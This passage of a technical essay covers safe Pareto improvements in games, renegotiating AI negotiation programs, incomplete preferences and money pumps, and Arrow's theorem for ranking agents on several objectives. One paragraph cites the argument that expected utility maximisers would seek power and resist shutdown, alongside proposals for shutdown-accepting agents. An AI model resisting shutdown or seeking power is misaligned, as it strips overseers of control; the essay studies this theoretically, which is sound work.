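Delegation is also difficult in practice because a country must see how the other side's commission makes decisions to check that it acts on the altered payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) introduced its version of token games partly for this reason. In these games, the players choose for themselves, and anyone can check afterwards whether they did what the slips required.

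Token games do not always need payments. In that paper's example, two countries dispute a sea passage, and each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2 through lotteries over outcomes, including some that the countries would never reach by default. For example, (5, 2) comes from (8, −1) with probability 2/3 and (−1, 8) with probability 1/3. (The paper's table gives −5.5 each for a naval clash in the token game, but the formula requires −4. An even lottery between (2, 2) and (−10, −10) would provide that.)

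### Programs that can read one another

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who do have probabilities for what the others will do. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then picks an action. The setting is idealised, but the motivating case is AI systems that negotiate for people and can inspect each other's workings.

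In a scheduling example, two AI assistants each pick a time for a meeting, which takes place only if they pick the same slot. The payoffs to their two principals are (3, 1) for slot 1, (1, 3) for slot 2, (1, 1) for slot 3, and (0, 0) for no meeting. If each principal is confident that the other's program will give way, both may submit programs that accept only their own favourite slot, and then no meeting takes place.

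A safe Pareto improvement here is a way of transforming programs. Let p be the pair of programs the players would have submitted, f(p) the transformed pair, and U(p) the players' payoffs from p. The transformation f is a safe Pareto improvement if U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every player and every p, with a strict gain for some player and some p. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct one by wrapping each original program, which they call the default, in a renegotiation program.

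1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. It works out which outcome the two defaults would produce together.
3. It looks up the improvement that each program proposes for that outcome.
4. If the proposals match, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it plays its part in the default outcome.

If both assistants propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, a clash gives (1, 1) instead of (0, 0). This construction does not assume that people play similar games similarly, because the programs can calculate the default outcome from the code.

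DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player always does at least as well in expectation by wrapping its default program in one that renegotiates, so it gains nothing in expectation by refusing in order to look tough. The result assumes that players are certain others won't punish renegotiation, meaning that when no renegotiation takes place, the other program treats the wrapped program exactly as it would treat the default inside it.

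The players still have to propose the same improvement. To make a match more likely, each program can announce a set of acceptable improvements, and this set may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions about punishment, this guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. They call the list of these payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the scheduling game it is (1, 1).

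Suppose the assistants would otherwise fail to meet. Player 1 can safely add every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. None of these outcomes gives player 2 more than the minimum, so they give player 2 no new reason to reject outcomes that player 1 prefers. Player 2 adds the corresponding outcomes, and the two additions overlap at (1, 1). If player 1 also accepted outcomes that were better for player 2, player 2 might withdraw an offer that player 1 liked more.

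The guarantee is modest, since a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each player 2 on average, twice the guaranteed amount. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that in bargaining games of this kind, there are always beliefs under which the players end up barely above the minimum, even if they renegotiate over many rounds and improve the outcome each time.

### When a token game can help

With payments, the players can divide any total up to the game's highest total. If an outcome already has the highest total, its payoffs must stay the same, because one player could gain only if another lost. Each player's new payoffs must also follow a straight line, mv + b, where v is the old payoff. If two different payoffs stay the same, all of that player's payoffs do. If one payoff between the player's lowest and highest stays the same, changing the others would lower either those above it or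 those below it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this reasoning in their 2026 paper to prove exactly when payments make a safe improvement possible, for any number of players. Call an outcome surviving if it remains after removing dominated actions. An improvement exists in two cases:

- No surviving outcome has the highest total in the full game.
- Some player gets the same payoff in every surviving outcome with the highest total, this is the player's highest or lowest surviving payoff, and the player has at least one other surviving payoff.

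Chicken with Concede is an example of the first case, since its surviving outcomes have totals of at most 6 and the highest total is 8. Without Concede, (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) all have the highest total, and payments cannot help. If we then raise player 1's prize for daring alone from 5 to 6, only (6, 1) has the highest total, so the game becomes an example of the second case. The best token game changes player 1's payoffs to 0.8v + 1.2 and leaves player 2's unchanged. It is a Pareto improvement, but player 2 gains nothing from it.

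The players may also be able to promise to destroy some of their own payoff. This can help when an outcome that is better for player 1 would also raise player 2's payoff off the line it has to stay on. In a two-player game without payments, such promises allow a safe improvement in exactly two cases. In the first, no surviving outcome is Pareto-optimal in the full game. In the second, only one surviving payoff pair is Pareto-optimal in the full game, and it includes the highest surviving payoff of a player who has more than one surviving payoff. If ordinary token games cannot help, adding these promises can benefit at most one player.

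Another method is to sell a bet to an outsider. In Chicken without Concede, the players promise always to play an outcome with a total of 6, whatever they write on their slips, and to use payments to reproduce the original payoffs. If both write "Dare", they must end up with −9 each, so together they pay out 24. Before playing, they sell the right to receive that 24 if it is paid out. A buyer who thinks each player will write "Dare" with probability 1/6 values this right at 24/36, or 2/3, so each player gains 1/3 however they play. If such a buyer will pay for any chance of a payout, this method fails only when all surviving outcomes have the same total and no eliminated outcome has a higher one. The buyer may lose money, as with any ordinary bet.

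### Results on random games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested every method except sales to outsiders on 350,000 random two-player games. Each player had the same number of actions, from 3 to 9, with 50,000 games of each size and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The last column of the table leaves out games in which only one player could ever gain.

| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe improvement | Games where each player can gain |
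|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Altered payoffs for representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Altered payoffs, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with destroyed payoffs | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments do far better than the rest in the first column, but 71% of their improvements are in games where only one player can gain. That player would have to offer the other something extra or rely on goodwill. In games where each player can gain, their advantage over a single agreed outcome with payments is only about three percentage points. A single outcome counts here only if it is at least as good for both players as every surviving outcome, so the players' expectations don't matter in games that have such an outcome.

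The frequencies also depend on the first assumption. If players also avoid actions that a random mixture of other actions strictly dominates, the frequency rises from 9.0% to 13.5% for plain token games and from 46.3% to 51.6% with payments. These games are random tables of numbers, unlike real disputes, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

### Disagreement over which improvement to adopt

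A game may have many safe improvements, and the players can disagree about which to use. Chicken with Concede has at least these three:

| Change to payoffs | Both dare | Only player 1 dares | Only player 2 dares | Both swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5v + 2.5 for both | −2, −2 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |
| v + 1 for both | −8, −8 | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 |
| v + 2 for player 1 only | −7, −9 | 7, 1 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

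A player who fears a collision will prefer the first, and a player who expects to win will prefer the second. Player 1 may hold out for the third. The players again face part of the original bargaining problem, though if they fail to agree they can still play the original game.

In the random games, payments made this problem harder. With token games and payments, the players' favourite improvements conflicted in 8.4% of all games. In those games, players who accepted the other's favourite got on average 8.6% of their maximum possible gain, while a standard compromise, the Nash bargaining solution, gave each player 62% on average. With altered payoffs for representatives and no payments, conflicts were rarer, and players averaged 46% when they accepted the other's favourite and 82% under the compromise. These calculations assume that all surviving outcomes are equally likely and that both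 players know this, so they leave out the disagreement about expectations that makes safe improvements attractive.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' guarantee is a partial answer, since their players can secure the Pareto meet minimum without first agreeing on one improvement. The players still need a common rule for choosing from the overlap of their sets, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that no player has a reason to dispute the choice of rule, because players can adjust their sets to get the same results under any rule.

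### Promises that both players want to break

After the slips "Swerve" and "Dare", player 1 receives 8 and owes 5 to player 2. Player 2 will concede only if that payment is certain. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* suggests that courts or the players' reputations could enforce such promises, since anyone can see whether the players kept them.

The promise after two "Dare" slips is harder to enforce. The players now face a 5/12 chance of a collision, and both would rather cancel the lottery and swerve. A court normally acts only when someone complains, and neither player would. But if they expect to cancel the lottery, writing "Dare" is no longer dangerous, and the token game loses the structure of Chicken. The players therefore need something that holds them to the lottery even when both want to cancel it, such as an automatic contract they cannot cancel.

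### When people play the two games differently

A collision in the token game gives each player −2 instead of −9, so a real player may fear it less, even though in theory the choice is the same. Suppose both players would have swerved in the original game, for (3, 3), but both write "Dare" in the token game. They get (−2, −2), so the supposedly safe improvement has made them worse off.

Labels and context can also affect play. Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate on an option that stands out, even if nothing in the payoffs favours it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of a game should include any context that matters, so games that differ in such context would not count as the same. This protects the assumption but means it applies to fewer real cases. They also warn that the assumption about dominated actions becomes implausible if representatives can make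 further commitments or play repeatedly. In a repeated game, for example, a player may choose a dominated action now to earn cooperation later.

### Anticipating the improvement

A safe improvement is safe relative to what the players would have done without it. If they know it is coming, they may change what they do.

In the scheduling game, suppose each assistant either insists on its principal's favourite slot or gives way to the other's. Without renegotiation, insisting is risky because it gets 0 if the other assistant also insists. If renegotiation settles every clash on slot 3, insisting gets 3 when the other gives way and 1 when it doesn't, while giving way always gets 1. Both assistants then have good reason to insist, and the result is (1, 1). If player 2's assistant would have given way without renegotiation, player 1 gets 1 instead of 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues' results do not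 rule this out, because they compare programs while holding the players' beliefs fixed.

Token games are less vulnerable to this, since they preserve the incentives to dare or swerve. Commitments made before the token game are still a danger, particularly when the players sell a claim to an outsider. The claim is worth more if a collision is likely, so the players could raise its price by first committing to play aggressively. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale and that the buyer cannot influence play. They also suggest keeping the sale price hidden in escrow until the game is over, since it could affect how the players judge each other.

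When players move in turn, the offer to renegotiate may reveal something about a player. One who readily accepts a softer collision may seem to fear a collision, so the other player may bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open when players would use safe improvements in such cases.

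## Choices that dominance leaves open

Players who use safe Pareto improvements must still bargain over which improvement to adopt. A single agent with several objectives has a similar difficulty when it must choose between two options and neither dominates the other.

Suppose an agent is booking a hotel for its user and scores each hotel on comfort and location. One hotel scores (5, 5) and another scores (7, 3). The agent might fail to rank them for any of four reasons:

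- It ranks hotels only by dominance, and neither hotel dominates.
- The user is indifferent, because two points of comfort are worth exactly two points of location to them.
- The hotels are incommensurable for the user, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either.
- The user gives comfort and location definite weights, but the agent doesn't know them.

The right response depends on the reason. An agent with an indifferent user can book either hotel. An agent that doesn't know the weights should ask, if asking is cheap. If the hotels are incommensurable, asking for exact weights is no use because the user has none to report, though the user may still want to make the choice. (Some philosophers also call such options "incomparable", but here that word only means that neither option dominates.)

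### The small-improvement test

A single choice can't separate indifference from incommensurability, since the user has no preference in either case. Philosophers separate them by improving one option slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. The argument is:

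1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) tests a lack of preference between two options by slightly improving one of them. If someone has no preference between two pots of ten one-dollar bills, adding an eleventh bill to the first will lead them to choose it. But a person with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

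The test rules out only indifference. Suppose the user has exact weights, and the agent knows only that the weight on comfort is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the first hotel improves to (5.1, 5.1), the agent still can't tell which hotel the user would prefer. Some philosophers think all apparent incommensurability is ignorance of this kind. Others, including John Broome, think "better than" is vague. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

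A large improvement in one option can leave the dominance ranking unchanged. The first hotel could improve from (5, 5) to (6.9, 100) and still not dominate (7, 3). An agent that ranks hotels only by dominance therefore leaves every trade-off open, even when users would find the choice obvious.

### Hard choices for an optimiser

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built as optimisers cannot identify incommensurable options. A weighted sum always makes one option better or the two equal. Pareto optimisation leaves both on the front, but it does the same when the user is indifferent or has a clear preference. In Wang's example, a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges are both Pareto-optimal, whether the consumer is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable. Wang accepts that Pareto optimisation is only meant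 to remove dominated options, but objects that no later step in the usual methods makes the distinction either.

This is correct about dominance because indifference and incommensurability are facts about the user's preferences, and a method that receives only the scores has no information about them. The broader claim about optimisers is too strong, since Wang's proposed solution is built from several ordinary reward models.

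Wang also says that the argument may not apply directly to language models, which in his view play the role of a decision-maker and do not weigh real options. His main examples are the planning software of self-driving cars and rules for allocating donated livers. Even so, a user whose agent books the wrong hotel has much the same complaint whether the agent chose it with a language model or a weighted sum.

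Wang derives three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. The first, "blockage", arises when no exact set of weights is correct. Experts might all be certain that fairness and efficiency both matter and that no exact ratio between them is right. An agent that needs an exact ratio cannot represent this view. The second, "untrustworthiness", is that people may hesitate to delegate serious decisions to an agent that never finds any choice hard. This objection is weaker because, as Wang points out, people have long relied on ordinary software with the same limitation.

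The third problem, "unreliability", concerns training data. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference by thinking it over. The recorded choice is the same in each case. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar criticism, that data collection often forces people to choose between options they cannot compare.

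Better data would help more than Wang suggests when he argues that choices alone cannot clearly separate incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. If people split evenly between A and B and still split evenly between A+ and B, indifference is a poor explanation. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes two other approaches. Some experimenters let people state that they cannot compare two options. Danan and Ziegelmeyer instead look for people who will pay a small price to postpone a choice, which an indifferent person has no reason to do. But someone who expects to learn more would also pay, so this method doesn't rule out uncertainty.

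### A range of weights

Wang's proposed solution is an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. If every model ranks A above B, the agent prefers A. If all of them give the two options equal scores, it is indifferent. If they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. Wang has not built the ensemble.

For the hotels, let w be the weight on comfort and 1 − w the weight on location, and suppose any w from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable. Each hotel's weighted sum is linear in w, so we only need to check the two ends of the range.

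| Hotel | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.6 | Compared with (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | – |
| (7, 3) | 4.6 | 5.4 | unranked |
| (10, 4) | 6.4 | 7.6 | better |

With this range, a gain on one score outweighs a loss on the other when it is more than 1.5 times as large, so the hotel at (10, 4) beats the one at (5, 5) without dominating it. Widening the range to 0.1–0.9 raises the required ratio to 9, and (10, 4) no longer beats (5, 5). If every weight from 0 to 1 is allowed, no gain can make up for a loss, and the comparison reduces to dominance. At the other extreme, a single weight gives a complete ranking.

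Even a wide range of weights can settle choices that dominance leaves open. Among the game-playing agents discussed earlier, replacing the reward-trained agent with the harm-penalty agent removes 56.35 violations but loses 2.02 points, which is worthwhile if violations get more than about 3.5% of the weight. Switching from the harm-penalty agent to the agent steered at α = 0.5 removes only 5.6 more violations and loses another 12.05 points, which is worthwhile only if violations get more than about 68% of the weight. All three agents are on the Pareto front, but the harm-penalty agent is the best of them for any weight on violations from 10% to 60%.

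Unlike pure dominance, these percentages depend on the scales used for points and violations. Someone also has to choose the ends of the range, but it is often much easier to agree that a weight lies between 0.1 and 0.6 than to agree on 0.35.

The ensemble represents indifference poorly. If two models weight two objectives differently, they can both give two hotels equal totals only when the hotels have identical scores. A user who values a point of comfort and a point of location equally is indifferent between (5, 5) and (7, 3), but the ensemble would classify this as a hard choice. With more objectives, indifference between different options is possible only where the models agree on an exchange rate.

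Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, which assumes that correct weights exist but are unknown. A common robust rule is to pick the option with the best worst case. An agent following it would book the (5, 5) hotel, because (7, 3) could be worth as little as 4.6, whereas the ensemble would make no choice. But models with different weights disagree in the same way whether the correct weights are unknown or don't exist, so the developer has to decide which situation applies.

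### Preferences without completeness

Decision theorists have a general version of this idea. Standard expected utility theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) shows that without this assumption, an agent's preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions, U, instead of a single one.

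Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, give the exact statement for a finite number of outcomes. Let p and q be lotteries, with p(x) the probability of outcome x under p. Then p is at least as good as q exactly when

Σₓ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σₓ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy the other usual axioms, with a slightly stronger version of continuity. Besides continuity, the main axioms are transitivity and independence. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change their ranking. The preferences are complete exactly when one utility function is enough to represent them.

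A range of weights is a special case in which every function in U is a weighted sum of the scores. The theorem also allows other functions, such as the smaller of a hotel's two scores. It doesn't depend on where U comes from, so it applies both to a user whose options are incommensurable and to an agent that is cautious because it doesn't know the user's weights.

### Swapping between unranked options

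According to Wang, an agent that has identified a hard choice can refer it to a person, pick arbitrarily, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. He thinks that no known system can revise its objectives as autonomously as people do, and that allowing this could be dangerous. A self-driving car also cannot refer every hard choice to its passenger, so in practice many agents will have to pick arbitrarily. People often seem to do the same. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes models of human choice in which a person narrows the options to those that no other option beats, then decides by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness.

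Picking arbitrarily between incomparable options can leave an agent worse off after a series of choices. Suppose the agent has booked the (5, 5) hotel and may exchange its booking. It swaps to (7, 3), which is incomparable with (5, 5), and then to (4.5, 4.5), which is incomparable with (7, 3). Dominance permits both swaps, but the original hotel dominates the final hotel.

This is a money pump. According to Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), money-pump arguments are meant to show that a kind of preference is irrational because someone who has it could know in advance every choice they would face and still pay for something they could have kept for free.

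Restricting the weight w to a range limits how much the agent can lose in each swap but doesn't prevent losses. With w between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent would refuse to exchange (7, 3) for (4.5, 4.5), because (7, 3) is always worth at least 4.6. It might still accept (4.7, 4.7), and further swaps could leave it worse off.

The problem matters in AI safety because people often argue that advanced agents will maximise expected utility. They reason that an agent that doesn't will pursue dominated strategies, and that advanced agents will avoid such strategies. They often add that expected utility maximisers would seek power and resist being shut down. Thornley replies that none of the theorems usually cited proves the first premise, and he has proposed using incomplete preferences to design agents that accept shutdown. If incomplete preferences inevitably led to dominated outcomes, capable agents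 might not keep them.

### A committee that moves only by Pareto improvement

The simplest protection is for the agent to swap only when the new booking dominates the current one. Each booking then dominates all the earlier ones, so the agent can never end up with a worse booking than the one it started with.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes such an agent as a committee whose members must all agree to any change. For example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. If they have a plain cheese pizza, they will accept either topping. Once they have one of the toppings, the member who wanted it vetoes a change to the other, so the committee keeps the topping it has. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, and that a finite number of members is enough when there are finitely many options. The smallest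 number of members needed is the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas.

The drawback is that the result depends on the starting point. An agent that starts with either (5, 5) or (7, 3) will never move to the other. Wentworth regards this as realistic for some systems. In a market, for example, traders will not spontaneously give their wealth to one another, so the current distribution of wealth affects which trades they accept.

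A committee can also miss improvements. Suppose the (5, 5) hotel will exchange its booking only for (7, 3), and the (7, 3) hotel will then offer an exchange for (6, 6). The committee refuses the first swap, so it stays at (5, 5) and never reaches (6, 6), which dominates (5, 5).

Wentworth later changed his mind about such committees. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members would do better by giving up some of their vetoes. In their example, two people share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows.

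| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either one. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They may therefore be stuck with mushroom even when they could get pepperoni in two swaps, by going through anchovy.

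Suppose John and David will start with a mushroom pizza with probability 0.6 and an anchovy pizza with probability 0.4. They will then get one offer, to trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, depending on which pizza they have. Before they know which one they will have, they agree to a contract in which John gives up his veto on the trade to anchovy with probability 2/3, and David gives up his veto on the trade to pepperoni for certain. The chance of ending with anchovy stays at 0.4, because as much probability moves into anchovy as out of it. The chance of mushroom falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of pepperoni rises from 0 to 0.4. Each person's expected value rises by 0.4.

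Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system has an incentive to complete its preferences whenever it prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. The small-improvement test checks for the same pattern. Wentworth and Lorell call their argument informal and list several weaknesses. For example, the system's members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they judge each trade. Two members with different beliefs about future offers might also fail to find probabilities that suit them both.

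### Remembering what the agent turned down

Thornley points out that the agent's preferences never force it into the money pump, because at (7, 3) it does not prefer (4.5, 4.5) and may refuse it. He proposes that an agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that gave up (5, 5) for (7, 3) would refuse (4.5, 4.5). It could still make the first swap, because the rule does not veto every incomparable swap.

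Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent once turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that turning down A led only to worse options, so it would have taken A. If the agent doesn't know which offers are coming, it may still end up worse off, but Thornley would blame its lack of information rather than its preferences.

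Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends the idea from single options to whole plans. The agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and avoids any that an acceptable plan previously beat. In the example with (6, 6), it would find at the start that swapping twice beats staying at (5, 5), so it would not miss the improvement as the committee does. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and that a version reasoning backwards from later choices also avoids dominated plans when outcomes are uncertain.

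Under uncertainty, dominance between average scores can also conflict with comparisons of the actual outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two booking sites has a (7, 3) hotel and which has a (3, 7) hotel, and the second site adds 0.1 to both of its hotel's scores. On average, the sites offer (5, 5) and (5.1, 5.1), so the second dominates. But whichever way the coin lands, the two hotels are incomparable. The "Never Worse Principle" says that an agent shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse, so it forbids preferring the second site. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory that allows incomplete preferences and obeys this principle must violate transitivity, which exposes the agent to a more serious money pump. An agent that ranks options by dominance between average scores satisfies transitivity but violates the principle. That seems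 better if the user cares about averages.

An agent that follows these rules may no longer have incomplete preferences in any useful sense. After choosing (7, 3) over (5, 5), it reliably refuses (4.5, 4.5), as if it had preferred (7, 3) all along. Petersen calls this worry "trammelling". He replies that several plans were permissible at the outset and the agent merely carries out the one it picked. Similarly, we can predict that a mule walking towards hay will reach it, but that doesn't mean the mule preferred hay to water. For some cases in which the agent hasn't foreseen its later choices, Petersen proves that its preferences don't become more complete unless new options appear, and that new options can complete them only to a limited extent.

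One objection, made in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is that this moves all the trammelling to the first step. The earlier result about mixture policies gives the objection some support. When an agent can mix policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of expected scores. So if the agent chooses a policy that no other dominates, it will then behave like an agent with fixed weights. Its preferences were incomplete only in that nothing determined those weights beforehand, and a second copy of the agent could have ended up with different ones.

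## Objectives treated as voters

Dominance leaves many trade-offs open, so evaluators who want a complete ranking of agents need a further rule for combining the scores. A group of people has the same problem when its members rank the options differently. Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's rankings into one. In the field's best-known result, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no such rule can meet five reasonable-looking conditions at once. Writers on engineering design have argued for decades about whether the result also applies to a single designer with several objectives.

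### The translation

| Agents with several scores | Elections |
|---|---|
| Objective | Voter |
| Policy | Candidate |
| Order of the policies on one objective | One voter's ranking |
| One policy scores higher on every objective | Every voter prefers the same candidate |
| One policy dominates another | At least one voter prefers the candidate and nobody prefers the other |
| Rule for ranking policies overall | Voting rule |

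If success and safety were voters in the first example, both would prefer P to R. The safety voter would prefer Q to S, and the success voter would be indifferent between them.

Pareto optimality is a property of an option within a set, whereas a Pareto condition is a requirement that a rule must meet whatever the rankings are. The weak Pareto condition requires a rule to rank X above Y whenever every voter strictly prefers X to Y. A rule that always ranks agents alphabetically would put P first in the example, and P is Pareto-optimal. But the rule violates the weak Pareto condition, because it would still put P first if Q beat P on both scores.

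Rules that reward equality can break the Pareto condition too. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an outcome that costs two people 1 and 2 with one that costs them 3 each. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, is 1/6 for the first and 0 for the second, so a rule that minimises the index picks the second, which is worse for both people. Evaluators who rank agents by how balanced their scores are could likewise prefer an agent that scores worse on every objective.

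### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that take one ranking from each voter and return an overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their modern form. For objectives and policies, they are:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule must work for every combination of rankings. With ties allowed, an objective can rank three policies in 13 ways, so two objectives produce 169 combinations.
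2. **Social ordering.** The result must be a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties. It must compare every pair of policies and contain no cycles.
3. **Weak Pareto.** If every objective ranks X above Y, the overall ranking must do so too.
4. **Non-dictatorship.** There must be no objective whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the other objectives favour.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of X and Y must depend only on how each objective orders X and Y.

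No rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that two voters are enough, so the theorem covers an evaluation that compares three agents on two scores if the rule uses only rankings. The problem does not arise with two policies, where counting the objectives in favour of each works well.

Ranking agents by success and using safety only to break ties makes success a dictator. Comparing each pair of agents by which one wins on more objectives can produce a cycle. Suppose success ranks three agents X, Y, Z, safety ranks them Y, Z, X, and low cost ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two of the three objectives. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785. In 1954 Kenneth May used it to explain why a person's own preferences sometimes form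 a cycle, because the person may be choosing whichever option is better on more criteria.

Dominance fails the second condition because it leaves some pairs unranked. Treating those pairs as ties doesn't help, because the hotel at (5, 5) would tie with (7, 3), and (7, 3) with (4.5, 4.5), yet (5, 5) dominates (4.5, 4.5). Allan Gibbard worked out which rules remain if ties may behave this way and Arrow's other conditions still hold. Under each of these rules, some group of voters gets its way when all its members agree, and each member has a veto, meaning that the overall ranking never goes against that member's strict preference. Under dominance, the group includes every objective.

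### Why the conditions conflict

The proof is short for two objectives. Suppose a rule meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship. Suppose also that it ranks policy X above policy Y in a case where X ranks above Y on success but below it on safety. By independence, it must rank X above Y in every such case, regardless of where a third policy Z ranks.

| Success ranking | Safety ranking | Overall ranking |
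|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X | X is above Y by assumption, and Y is above Z by weak Pareto, so X is above Z |
| Z, X, Y | Y, Z, X | Z is above X by weak Pareto, and X is above Y by assumption, so Z is above Y |

In the top row, success ranks X above Z, safety ranks Z above X, and success prevails. By independence, success prevails whenever the two objectives disagree about X and Z in this way. The bottom row gives the same result for Z over Y. Repeating the argument from these new pairs covers every other pair in both directions, so success prevails in every disagreement. A similar step covers pairs that safety ranks equally, so success is a dictator.

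If the rule had put Y above X instead, the same argument would have made safety the dictator. The rule cannot declare X and Y tied. If it did, X would tie with Y in the top row and Y would still be above Z, so X would again be above Z. Success would then prevail on X and Z, and therefore on every other pair, including X and Y, which contradicts the tie.

A human judge would avoid this by letting either success or safety win when its lead is large. The rule cannot, because rankings don't record the size of a lead.

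### A dominated agent that changes the winner

Evaluators often want to add scores that have different units. A common method rescales each score so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose agent A completes 10 tasks an hour with a safety mark of 50, and agent B completes 8 with a safety mark of 60. A gets 1 for speed and 0 for safety, and B gets the reverse, so they tie.

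| Field | Total for A | Total for B | Total for the third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 50) and B (8, 60) | 1 | 1 | – |
| A, B and C (0, 55) | 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| A, B and D (9, 0) | 1.83 | 1 | 0.5 |

B dominates C, so nobody has a reason to choose C. But adding C widens the range of speeds from 2 tasks an hour to 10, which cuts the value of A's lead on speed from 1 to 0.2, so B now wins. Similarly, A dominates D, but adding D widens the range of safety marks from 10 points to 60, which cuts the value of B's lead on safety from 1 to about 0.17, so A now wins. A developer could therefore help one agent win by entering a second agent that the first dominates.

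Arrow's condition compares different rankings of the same options, not the results of adding or removing options. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a long dispute over whether Arrow himself confused the two ideas. The example also violates Arrow's condition if all three agents stay in the field and the third agent's scores change from (0, 55) to (9, 0). A still leads B on speed and B still leads A on safety, but the winner changes from B to A.

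Using ranks instead of rescaled scores does not solve the problem. The Borda count gives 3 points for first place out of three, 2 for second and 1 for third. If the third option is C, B beats A by 5 points to 4, but if it is D, A beats B by 5 to 4.

Evaluators could restore the tie between A and B by removing dominated agents before rescaling. But agents on the Pareto front can also break the tie. Adding one at (0, 61) makes B beat A by 1.71 to 1, and adding one at (11, 0) instead makes A beat B by 1.5 to 1.

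Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, show that a chart designers commonly use, which counts each design's wins in pairwise comparisons, gives the same results as the Borda count. The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they doubt that this does as much damage in practice as in theory. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Engineering Design* likewise argues that breaking Arrow's condition is not automatically irrational. This view has some merit, because evaluators who don't know what counts as a good safety mark can get some idea from the marks of other agents, so those agents are not entirely irrelevant. However, the evidence then depends on which agents are being compared.

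*Pugh Controlled Convergence and Social Choice Theory* examines a design method that compares every option with one reference design. In about one-third of cases in a typical application, the choice was wrong or depended on which reference the designers used. That figure covers all possible combinations of ranks for a given number of designs and criteria, so it may not match the rate in real projects.

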